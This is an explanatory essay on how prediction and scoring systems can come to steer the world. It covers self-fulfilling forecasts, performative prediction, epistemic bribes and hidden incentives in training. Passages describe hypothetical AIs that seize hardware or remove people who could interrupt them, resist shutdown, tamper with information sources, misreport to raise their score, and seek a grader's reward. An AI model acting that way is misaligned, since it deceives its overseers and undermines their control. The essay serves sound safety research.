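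Scientist AI is also meant to propose experiments based on how much it would learn from them. The system would sample a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory, then the outcome that this theory predicts. A network would learn to estimate information gain from many such samples, and a GFlowNet would propose experiments with high estimates. People would carry them out after a safety check. Bengio and colleagues warn that the AI might try to tamper with the sources of information gain, and propose to exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider. Their warning is compatible with Orseau's claim that knowledge can't be faked, because Orseau's agent calculates information gain exactly. Scientist AI would rely on a learned estimate, which can be high even for an experiment from which nobody learns anything.

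### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goes further and describes goals in the same format as beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents a version in which the agent has a goal distribution g, which assigns a high probability to observations the agent would like to receive. The agent chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

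F(π) = Σ E[ −log g(x_t) ] − Σ I(z_t ; x_t)

Here x_t is the observation at step t and z_t is the hidden state of the world. The first term is the expected surprise of the observations, measured against the goal. The second, the mutual information, is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from each observation. Levine writes that "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true" and gives the example of an animal whose goal distribution strongly favors a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising under that distribution, so the animal puts on a coat.

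Levine shows that any bounded utility over observations can be written as a distribution g, since the utility equals log g plus a constant. We therefore can't tell from the format alone whether a distribution is a belief or a goal, just as the rain-loving gardener's ratings looked the same as the ranker's scores.

A well-known objection to active inference is that an agent minimizing surprise should go to a dark, quiet room and stay there. The objection is correct if the agent measures surprise against its own predictions instead of a separate goal. Suppose a garden agent can run the sprinkler, leave it off or cover the lawn with a waterproof sheet. If we leave out the information term for now, the expected surprise of each action (with natural logarithms) is as follows.

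| Action | Chance of wet grass | Surprise against the goal (wet 0.9, dry 0.1) | Surprise against the agent's own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the sprinkler | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Leave it off | 0.29 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Cover the lawn | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

The agent runs the sprinkler when it has the goal distribution, but covers the lawn when its own predictions replace the goal, because grass that is always dry is completely predictable. This is equivalent to the dark room, and Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does the same thing when it feeds itself a predictable sequence.

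Levine gives the goal distribution and the information term as the standard answers to the objection. The goal distribution matters more, because the information term can't answer the objection alone. An observation can't carry more information about the hidden state than its own entropy, so if the agent uses its own predictions as the goal, subtracting the information term never brings the score below zero. The covered lawn already scores zero, so no other action can score lower. The information term makes a difference once the goal is separate from the predictions. For example, if g gives every observation the same probability, the first term is the same for all policies, and the agent only seeks information.

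The agent that covers the lawn has no goal distribution, and its score is the uncertainty of its own forecast. That score would be harmless if it were used only to choose between forecasts, but using it to choose between actions makes it a preference for a predictable garden.

Storing beliefs and goals in the same format also makes it important to keep them separate. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, a forum post about the brain, points out that if rewards directly trained perception, a system rewarded for looking at beautiful ocean scenes would learn to interpret everything it saw as one. In the garden, a network that scored explanations by how pleasant they were would report rain during a drought, and an agent relying on that report wouldn't turn on the sprinkler.

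### Bostrom's argument about powerful searches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that software searching for solutions could take action in the world even if nobody gave it a goal there. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may first plan how to carry it out, including what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. It scores these plans by an internal criterion, such as the probability of finding a satisfactory solution in the time allowed. A plan that scores well might start with "the acquisition of additional computational resources and the elimination of potential interrupters", who include people.

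Planning a search in this way is a form of metareasoning, so the value of computation helps show what Bostrom's argument leaves out. Skalse objects in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* that the argument jumps from solving a problem to steering the environment without explanation. In *Learning to select computations*, computations have no external effects and enter the calculation only as penalties. A system could always choose perfectly among such computations and never buy a processor, because buying one isn't among its options. The argument needs an explanation of how buying one becomes an option and why it would then score well.

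A participant in the discussion of Skalse's post described a hypothetical AI that searches over programs, predicts which will produce the answer soonest and runs that one. Some program might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves that reach a nearby wireless router, use the internet to break into a bank account, and order extra hardware for someone to plug in. If the answer then arrived sooner than on the old machine, the AI would choose this program. It would be changing the world to solve its problem faster, even though it did not aim to put the solution into practice.

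The result depends on how the AI measures speed. Suppose a calculation takes an hour on the present machine, and a program can spend ten minutes acquiring a machine ten times faster. The program finishes in 16 minutes, so it ranks above the ordinary one if the AI measures clock time. It ranks below if the AI counts steps of computation, because it does the same calculation plus the work of getting the hardware. The participant acknowledged that a fixed formula for estimating speed, like those in complexity theory, would remove the program's advantage.

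The AI must also recognize that the unusual program is fast, which requires some knowledge of routers, banks and deliveries. Skalse replied that an optimization algorithm inside a very intelligent system doesn't necessarily have access to what the whole system knows. The participant answered that the chosen program could work out a model of the world for itself, using the hardware as a kind of sense organ. That might explain how the program succeeds once it is running, but not how the AI identifies it beforehand. Without knowledge of such things, the AI would have to find the program by running candidates and timing them.

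Another participant commented that an AI looking for a cure for cancer, with an accurate model of its own situation, could work out that nobody will be cured if people switch it off five minutes before it finishes. Skalse found it plausible that a system that produces plans for achieving some result would start to steer its environment, and considered this compatible with the distinction in the post. The householder could also switch off the wet-grass ranker before it finishes, but that possibility doesn't affect the scores of rain, sprinkler and snow, so it gives the ranker no reason to guard the switch.

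Some parts of the argument are now ordinary engineering. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs the benefit of computation against the time it takes, for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. It counts reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results toward the total time of a task. It also notes that these are not all internal computations, since a tool can return information and carry out actions at the same time. An agent that chose its steps by this standard would use real elapsed time to compare options that include actions in the world. To choose to acquire hardware, it would still need to think of that option and predict that it would save time, but the formal theory's assumption that computations are harmless wouldn't rule it out.

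A score that chooses computations therefore doesn't become a preference about the world, as long as the computations affect only the system's own memory, the penalties for using them follow a fixed rule and the utility is accuracy. A score that chooses observations does become a preference, though perhaps only about where a camera points. If the score can choose actions more broadly, even one for accuracy or information can favor a covered lawn, a dug-up garden or a machine that nobody can switch off. The score is a preference about the world if an option's score depends on how the world would respond to that option. The score of "it snowed" depends on the evidence about last night, and it would be the same whatever the householder did after hearing it.

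## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Unlike an explanation of last night's weather, a forecast can affect the event it describes, because people may read it in time to act. Its expected score then depends partly on how they respond. A score that measures only accuracy can therefore be higher for forecasts that lead to one outcome than for forecasts that lead to another, although neither outcome appears in its formula.

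### A forecast that can ruin a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the published figure is below 60%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 30% chance of failing. If the figure is 60% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance of failure rises to 98%.

Only two forecasts are correct once people have read them. A forecast of 0.30 keeps depositors calm, so the chance is 0.30, and a forecast of 0.98 starts a panic, so the chance is 0.98. Each is a self-fulfilling forecast, or fixed point. Both are stable because a slightly different forecast would produce the same reaction, so a forecaster who corrected it would return to 0.30 or 0.98.

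The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is the garden network's training loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better.

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance after publication | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | −0.37 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.10 |

The calculation for the first row is 0.30 × ln 0.30 + 0.70 × ln 0.70. The forecasts of 0.30 and 0.98 are equally accurate, but 0.98 scores much better because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Even 0.70, which is badly wrong, scores better than an accurate 0.30 because it also starts the panic.

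A system that compares all possible forecasts by expected score will publish 0.98, and the bank will almost certainly fail. The system selects forecasts that make the outcome predictable, whether the bank fails or survives. If some reassuring forecast made the bank 99% safe, the system would publish that instead.

Another system might never compare the two. It makes a forecast, works out what would happen if people read it, and corrects the figure. If it starts from 0.50, it finds that the chance would be 0.30, changes its forecast to 0.30 and stops. If it starts from 0.70, it ends at 0.98. This is no better for the bank, but the system reaches 0.98 because of where it started, not because that forecast scores higher.

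### Whether a predictor chooses

The forum user interstice argued in *Predictors as Agents* (2019) that a powerful predictor would behave like the first system. In the post's example, a network learns to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory. The researchers consult its predictions when they choose projects and hire people, so the predictions partly determine what the camera records. To be accurate, the network has to find a prediction that remains true after people have seen it. Several predictions will probably meet this condition, some describing futures that are easier to predict in detail than others, and interstice expected the network to output the one on which it scored best.

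In a smaller example, Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, of plotting against him and checks what the network predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumors about her, and she responds by denouncing him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. A network that chose the more predictable story would therefore decide whether they quarrel.

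In an update, interstice withdrew the argument. Suppose the network currently outputs two self-fulfilling predictions, A 70% of the time and B 30%. Since each comes true when the network outputs it, the training data will also contain A 70% of the time. The network already matches that distribution, so training only improves its description of A and doesn't move it toward B, even if B is easier to predict well.

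The arithmetic of log loss confirms this. Training raises the probability of A by an amount proportional to 1/0.7 each time A occurs, and lowers it by an amount proportional to 1/0.3 each time B occurs. Because A occurs seven times in ten and B three times, these changes cancel on average. The proportions may drift, and interstice still expected simpler predictions to get more weight because networks learn them more easily, but neither effect is a search for the prediction with the best score.

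The comments under the post show that the training procedure affects which prediction training favors. One participant pointed out that trying many random settings of the weights and keeping the best performer would select networks that output the easier prediction. Another described a procedure closer to gradient descent, for an idealized predictor with two stable answers. It samples a million outcomes under the current answer, moves the answer 1% of the way toward what those outcomes imply, and repeats this thousands of times. In the participant's example, it settled on the answer with the worse expected log loss because it had started on that side.

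Before retracting, interstice had replied that a network would need some internal method for finding self-fulfilling predictions, and that training would tune this method for low loss like everything else in the network. The choice among self-fulfilling predictions would then happen inside the network, even if the training procedure never made it. But the tuning would need a source, and in the 70/30 example each update compares a prediction only with the outcome that followed it, never with the outcome that a different prediction would have caused. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything, in training or in the network, compares self-fulfilling predictions by score, which would let the score affect what happens in the world.

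Abram Demski wrote a short story about this problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which a machine predicts whatever its users ask about. The characters argue over whether a machine trained only to reduce its prediction error would manipulate people into being predictable. A reply to the story, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how the machine could arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy by accident. Its operators ask the same question repeatedly, and the machine treats its last published answer as a fact about the world when it makes the next prediction. The answers keep changing until publishing one no longer changes the machine's prediction.

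The reply credits Demski with the idea that the machine might predict this whole exchange and give the final answer immediately. In the bank example, a machine whose first estimate was 0.70 could predict the correction and publish 0.98 straight away. To the newspaper, it would look the same as a machine that chose 0.98 for the score it would earn. The editors could tell the two apart by checking what the machine publishes when its first estimate is 0.50, because only the machine that compares scores would still publish 0.98.

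### When the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their real beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The log and quadratic scores are both strictly proper. The proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but that most later work has left it implicit.

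Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that without it, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate when people respond gradually to the forecast. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast was at least honest, because the depositors' reaction jumped at 60% and was otherwise flat.

Suppose that a different bank has only one self-fulfilling forecast, 0.30, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of failure by a fifth of a point. If p is the forecast, the chance of failure is

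f(p) = 0.30 + 0.2 × (p − 0.30)

The expected quadratic score, with q for the actual chance f(p), is

S = 2 × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)²

An honest forecast of 0.30 scores 0.580, but the best forecast, about 0.23, scores 0.585 even though the chance of failure is then about 0.29. Slightly understating the risk lowers the score very little, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. It also makes the bank a little safer and therefore more predictable, which raises the score in direct proportion to the understatement. So some forecast slightly below the honest one always scores higher here. This wouldn't be true if the honest forecast were 0.50, where the slope of the quadratic score is zero.

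Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, including ones where the world dampens the forecast's influence, as it does here. If people's responses vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-fulfilling, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For yes-or-no questions under the quadratic score, the error is at most the forecast's influence multiplied by its distance from 0.50. For the second bank, that limit is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05, which is the actual error.

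They also give a bank example of their own, in which the chance of failure is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling, although a forecaster who started near 0.6 and kept correcting would move away from it. The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected quadratic score of 0.82. But a forecaster who wanted only the best score would announce that the bank was certain to fail. The chance of failure would then be about 95%, and the expected score would be 0.89.

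To see how large such errors might be, they simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, in which the probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. The average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. These are toy worlds, and nobody knows how strongly people would respond to a real system's forecasts. But the simulations suggest that errors of several percentage points would be common if the system knew exactly how people would respond and maximized its score.

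Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a network trained on one might be inaccurate over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the error below a certain size for every way the outcome might respond to the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

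Even a rule that guarantees accuracy can rank one honest forecast above another. For the first bank, a rule that gave much more weight to accuracy at low probabilities would give 0.30 a better score than 0.98. The depositors would prefer this, but whoever wrote the rule would have decided which outcome the system brings about.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to change the comparison. The forecaster holds the actual chance fixed, finds the forecast that best fits it, and only then looks at how publication would change the chance. Repeating this, whether by calculation or by retraining on the outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, leads to an honest forecast under suitable conditions. The starting point then determines which one. (Another approach is to ask for forecasts conditional on a particular published answer.)

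### Epistemic bribes

Philosophers reached the same problem by asking what people should believe. On one popular view, beliefs should be as accurate as possible, and the rules of rational belief are good ways to achieve that. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves tested this view on cases where holding a belief affects the facts.

In the Leap case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps. If his credence (his degree of belief) that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. Every credence is therefore self-fulfilling. The expected squared error is

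x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This is 0.25 when Bob is half confident, and zero when he is certain of success or certain of failure. If he aims only at accuracy, the two extremes are equally good, even though he falls into the chasm when he is certain of failure.

In Greaves's harder case, Imps, Emily sees a child playing on the lawn in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. Suppose her credence that each of the ten will come out matches that probability.

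| Credence in the visible child | Squared error for that child | Expected squared error for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Emily does best by denying that there is a child in front of her, because all ten other children are then certain to come out and she is right about each of them. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, because she accepts one falsehood in return for many truths. With four other children, she would do equally well whether or not she denied it, and with fewer, denying it would leave her worse off.

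Some scoring rules make the full bribe unattractive. The log score gives an infinite loss for certainty in a falsehood, so Emily shouldn't lower her credence in the visible child to zero. But her best credence is still only about 0.06, which gives a total expected loss of 4.16, compared with 6.93 if she believed what she saw.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, replied that this calculation evaluates the wrong thing. We judge the act of adopting a belief by what it causes, but we judge the state of having that belief by how well it fits the world, as Anscombe judged the detective's list. In their example, a God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, and the belief is good because it is then true, not because it caused the light.

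After taking the bribe, Emily is certain that all ten children will come out and that the child in front of her doesn't exist. She also knows that her credences would be less accurate about the actual world than a set that differed only in assigning 1 to the visible child's existence. If she switched to that set, half the other children would probably stay indoors, but this effect of switching doesn't change which set better fits the world as it is. Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe may be the best act for someone who wants accuracy, but that the resulting state of belief is irrational.

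Their test resembles the comparison that Oesterheld and colleagues recommend, since both hold the world fixed while comparing beliefs. It rules out the bribe, but more than one forecast can pass it. For the first bank, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.98 each fit the world that exists after publication, and so does every credence Bob might have before he jumps. A network that ranked forecasts this way could still end up predicting panic, but not because panic scores better.

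*Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) accepts that beliefs should be evaluated by their accuracy but argues that Greaves left out most of Emily's beliefs. Her credences in claims about eleven children commit her to credences in every logical combination of those claims. Before the bribe, for example, she has credence 0.5 in "the visible child is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out", which is the right probability. Afterwards she is certain that the statement is false, although it is true.

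There are 2,048 possible combinations of children on the lawn, and 2 to the power of 2,048 statements about which one is actual. Averaged over all these statements, Emily's squared error is about 0.25 if she believes what she sees and 0.50 if she takes the bribe. If she takes the bribe, she is completely wrong about exactly half of the statements, which is as inaccurate as consistent credences can be.

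Joyce and Weatherson warn against overstating this result. It covers a believer who becomes certain of a completely specific falsehood, and they suspect that smaller departures from the evidence will often still improve accuracy. In Imps, for example, if Emily lowers her credence in the visible child from 1 to 0.4, her expected error over all the statements falls very slightly, from 0.2498 to 0.2485. Under the log score, the loss for the full combination of children is the sum of the losses for the individual children, so a credence of 0.06 remains far better than the credence of 1 that her evidence supports.

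The reply is also less helpful for systems that people score on a short list of questions. Joyce and Weatherson note that meteorologists commonly score rain forecasts day by day. In their example, Ankita is sure that one storm will arrive, and gives it a 75% chance of coming on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday, and Bojan gets the better score (a total squared error of 1, against 1.125) even though he missed the storm. A network trained on such a list could face Emily's original bribe, because its loss would not count the compound statements it would get wrong.

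Not everyone wants to rule out the bribes. The *Counterfactualism Handout*, for instance, defends a norm that critics say permits them. For safety, the disagreement about rationality matters less than the risk of misreporting. A system that treats its own beliefs or reports as acts, and chooses them for their total accuracy, may misreport something obvious in order to influence something else.

### Marking down an answer for its consequences

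A predictor might also come to choose between answers without comparing their results. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) describes how this could happen by mistake. Byrnes imagined a system that fills in missing words. To do this well, it considers several hypotheses about the whole passage, including what comes later, and picks the most coherent one. Looking ahead is useful even for a single word, since whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the word that follows.

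Suppose this system has learned that after it completes the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", someone will have it read journal articles about the material it names. It considers pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be nonsense, while articles about hematite are clear and sensible. The hypothesis "pyrite, followed by a pyrite article" therefore seems implausible, and the system answers "hematite". It has chosen its answer partly because of what the answer would lead to, even though it was only ranking hypotheses by plausibility.

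In the comments, interstice objected that this is bad reasoning. If an answer of "pyrite" guarantees an article about pyrite, and such articles are usually nonsense, then the system should predict nonsense after "pyrite", and the nonsense is not evidence against the answer. Byrnes agreed that the step was illogical but thought a system relying on rough heuristics could still make it, as people do when they commit the conjunction fallacy and judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

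Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the next article will be nonsense. It then learns that "pyrite" always leads to nonsense. These three beliefs can't all be right. The system should raise the chance of nonsense to at least 0.6. If it lowers the probability of pyrite to 0.1 instead, it makes the mistake of letting an answer's expected consequences count against that answer. Byrnes thought that a system would make the right correction more often than not, but saw no way to guarantee it when the system is unsure what causes what.

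A second source of the problem, which interstice also identified, is choosing the single most probable continuation. Suppose "pyrite" has a probability of 0.6 and could be followed by any of a hundred equally likely articles, while "hematite" has a probability of 0.4 and could be followed by any of ten. Each continuation about pyrite then has a probability of 0.006, and each one about hematite has 0.04. A system that picks the most probable continuation will answer "hematite", even though "pyrite" is the more probable answer. If it samples continuations in proportion to their probabilities, it will answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, as it should, and the later articles won't influence the choice.

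Byrnes's more alarming example was a system that fills a gap in a news report with a plea for help from inside a computer, asking for an input of zeros. The plea is a very improbable continuation, but if the system expects people to comply, the long run of zeros afterward is easy to predict. A search that adds up plausibility over the whole passage might therefore select the plea. But interstice replied that gradient descent would discourage the plea, because those words are wrong when the system outputs them, and no update rewards the system for making later words easier to predict. Byrnes answered that the system might work out the trick by abstract reasoning even if training had never rewarded it, and invited readers to test whether language models do anything like this.

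By 2021, in *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning*, Byrnes expected gradient descent to correct faults of this general kind. In training on ordinary text, a network that avoided every word followed by a confusing passage would often mispredict existing documents, and each error would weaken the habit. The solar cell question provides no such correction, because nobody has recorded the right answer and the network receives text only about the material it named. So training on other text has to remove the habit before the weights are fixed and people start acting on the answers.

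## Which training procedures reward influence on the world

A network that compares forecasts by how they would score after publication can steer events, for instance by announcing that a bank is about to fail. Training is more likely to produce such a network if it rewards forecasts for their effects. Training procedures differ in whether they do this, even when they use the same loss.

### Two terms in the gradient

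Suppose a network trains on a fixed dataset of N cases, z₁ to z_N. Its loss is

L(φ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; φ)

where φ is the network's weights and ℓ(zᵢ; φ) is the loss on case i. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the average of the gradients on the individual cases. It has no other part, because the cases stay the same whatever the weights are.

Once people read the network's forecasts and react to them, the weights also affect which cases occur. If p(z; φ) is the probability of case z while a network with weights φ is in use, the loss and its gradient are

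L(φ) = Σ p(z; φ) ℓ(z; φ)

∇L(φ) = Σ p(z; φ) ∇ℓ(z; φ) + Σ ℓ(z; φ) ∇p(z; φ)

where the sums run over all possible cases. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive the same two terms. The first measures how a change in the weights would improve the fit to the cases that now occur, and the second how it would replace those cases with easier ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, divide the loss in a similar way into "learning" and "steering", and the names suit the terms of the gradient too.

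Suppose the garden network forecasts each evening whether the grass will be wet the next morning. When the householder reads that the grass will probably be wet, they decide not to use the lawn and let the sprinkler run. If the forecast is p, the chance of wet grass is 0.10 + 0.75p, so 0.40 is the only self-fulfilling forecast. The loss is the squared error, and for simplicity, training adjusts p directly.

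| Forecast | Actual chance | Learning term | Steering term | Sum | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.20 | +0.75 | +0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | +0.30 | −0.75 | −0.45 | 0.15 |

Gradient descent lowers the forecast when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. If it uses only the learning term, the forecast settles at 0.40 from any starting point. If it uses both terms, the forecast falls to 0 when it starts below 0.55 and rises to 1 when it starts above 0.55. A network that forecasts 0 is wrong one morning in ten, but its loss is less than half the loss at 0.40 because the householder now keeps the grass dry and predictable.

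Backpropagation on stored data computes only the learning term, because it treats the recorded mornings as fixed. Exaggerating would still lower the network's loss after deployment, but this does not affect the update. *Performative Power* (2022) calls training on historical data "ex-ante" optimization and contrasts it with optimizing the loss after deployment, which lets a firm with enough influence steer its users into producing data the firm prefers.

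Izzo and colleagues regard the missing steering term as a defect, because they want the lowest possible loss after deployment. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent, deploys a series of models, uses the most recent ones to estimate how the data change with the weights, and adds the steering term to each update. Someone who wants a forecaster that is not rewarded for influencing events would want to make sure the term is left out.

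### Settled answers and open forecasts

A developer can include the steering term without calculating it. Suppose they release several versions of the garden network to different households, record the errors for a month and keep the version with the lowest loss. The version that always forecasts 0 would have a lower loss than the honest one. The same thing can happen if backpropagation produced every version and the developer used results after release only to choose between checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training).

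Numerical differentiation has the same problem. It changes each weight slightly, runs the network again and measures the new loss. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes notes that this takes 1,000,001 runs for a million weights, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Byrnes also considers backpropagation safer, because if a network happened to find a way to corrupt its own training signal, backpropagation would be as likely to remove that behavior as to keep it, whereas trial and error and numerical differentiation would keep and refine it.

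Byrnes distinguishes prediction from postdiction by whether the answer is still open when the learner guesses, rather than by the training procedure. In postdiction the answer is already settled, so no guess can change it. A passenger who boards a train at 8:00 expecting to arrive before 9:00, and arrives at 9:15, would be learning from a prediction if they asked what they should have concluded at 8:00, when the outcome was open. Byrnes thinks that people and machine-learning systems rarely learn this way, and that a system trained only on settled answers still becomes good at forecasting because it learns patterns that continue into the future.

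| Procedure | Answer settled before the guess | Answer still open |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on stored data | No steering term | The steering term exists, but the update omits it |
| Comparing measured results | Only tampering with the record could help | The comparison includes the steering term |

### Drift through retraining alone

Forecasts can change the world even when every update omits the steering term, and the next round of data then comes from the changed world. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes this cycle as common when a model makes predictions about people.

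Byrnes gives the example of a network that learns to predict a stock's price while some investors secretly read its predictions. When it keeps predicting a rise that doesn't come, the investors conclude that the stock is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. They do nothing when it keeps predicting a fall, because they don't like betting against stocks. Its predictions of a rise are therefore seldom wrong, while its predictions of a fall often are, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

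Suppose the price rises on 50% of days when the investors don't buy and on 90% of days when they do, and they buy whenever the network puts the chance of a rise above 50%. An accurate network starts at about 50%. Eventually a run of rises pushes its estimate slightly above 50%, the investors buy, and the new data support an estimate of 90%. Only a very long run of days without a rise would then bring the estimate back down. Although each update only fits the network to recorded prices, the network ends up with a self-fulfilling forecast that moves the market.

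Byrnes suggests three ways to prevent this. People could leave the network alone until training ends for good, and then study what it has learned. They could read its guesses but not act on them in ways that affect its later data. Or they could tell the network what they read and did, so that it can learn that the stock rose because investors saw its guess and bought. Byrnes says a network might still make mistakes about such causes early in training, but doesn't consider them especially worrying.

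Retraining can change the world a lot, but it doesn't search for a world that is easy to predict. In the garden example, suppose the network starts by forecasting 0 and retrains on each round of results, with no information that the householder reads its forecasts. Its forecasts go from 0 to 0.10, then 0.175, and approach 0.40. They become better calibrated, but the grass becomes harder to predict, so the loss after deployment rises from 0.10 to 0.15, then 0.18, and approaches 0.24.

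*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the topic to machine learning, gives a condition under which such a process settles down. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's presentation of the result, ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β measures how quickly the loss's slope changes with the data. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the garden, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.75, so the distance shrinks by a quarter each round. The theorem doesn't cover the stock example because the investors' reaction jumps at 50%.

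A stable model is the one that best fits the data that appear while it is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber because those data provide no evidence against it, even if a different model would do better once deployed. A developer who looked only at current data would therefore have no reason to change a network that always predicts the stock will rise.

### Hidden incentives

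Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence over future data. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss stays the same.

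In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no randomness in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the false prediction.

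The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did make the false prediction. Each learner still used gradient descent to reduce its current error, but the copying step favored learners that had made their own later task easier.

In a second test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gained half a point in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, even when the copying happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round,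 so its current reward already includes the benefit when learners are compared.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed for the same reason even without a population. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating with defecting after defecting, and cooperating after cooperating earns more reward. An algorithm can therefore respond to its effect on later rounds even if its designers set it to ignore the future.

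Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that predicted what users would click on. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, so the learners had to be fairly good at predicting clicks before the incentive had an effect.

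As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This brought the results of the two simple tests close to those of ordinary training, except that cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. The remedy didn't work well in the recommender. The systems were tiny and the researchers had built in the opportunities for influence, so the results don't indicate how often the problem occurs in practice. They do show that selecting among learners can reward influence even when the training of each learner does not.

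### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is designed to reward consequences. A standard algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, and doesn't require a model of how the action produced the reward. Izzo and colleagues propose a calculation of the same form, as one way to estimate the steering term.

Even a system that only explains things faces this pressure if its reward depends on how someone reacts. Suppose the householder rates each explanation of the wet grass, and would rather hear that it rained than that they left the sprinkler on. Training on the ratings would favor "rain" because of its effect on the householder, regardless of what the water meter shows. Bengio and colleagues make the same criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots.

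In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this kind of training on a large model. They tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, measuring how much each one's behavior depended on what it believed its grader would reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. It usually rewards what developers want, so a model that tries to satisfy the grader usually behaves like one that tries to satisfy the developers.

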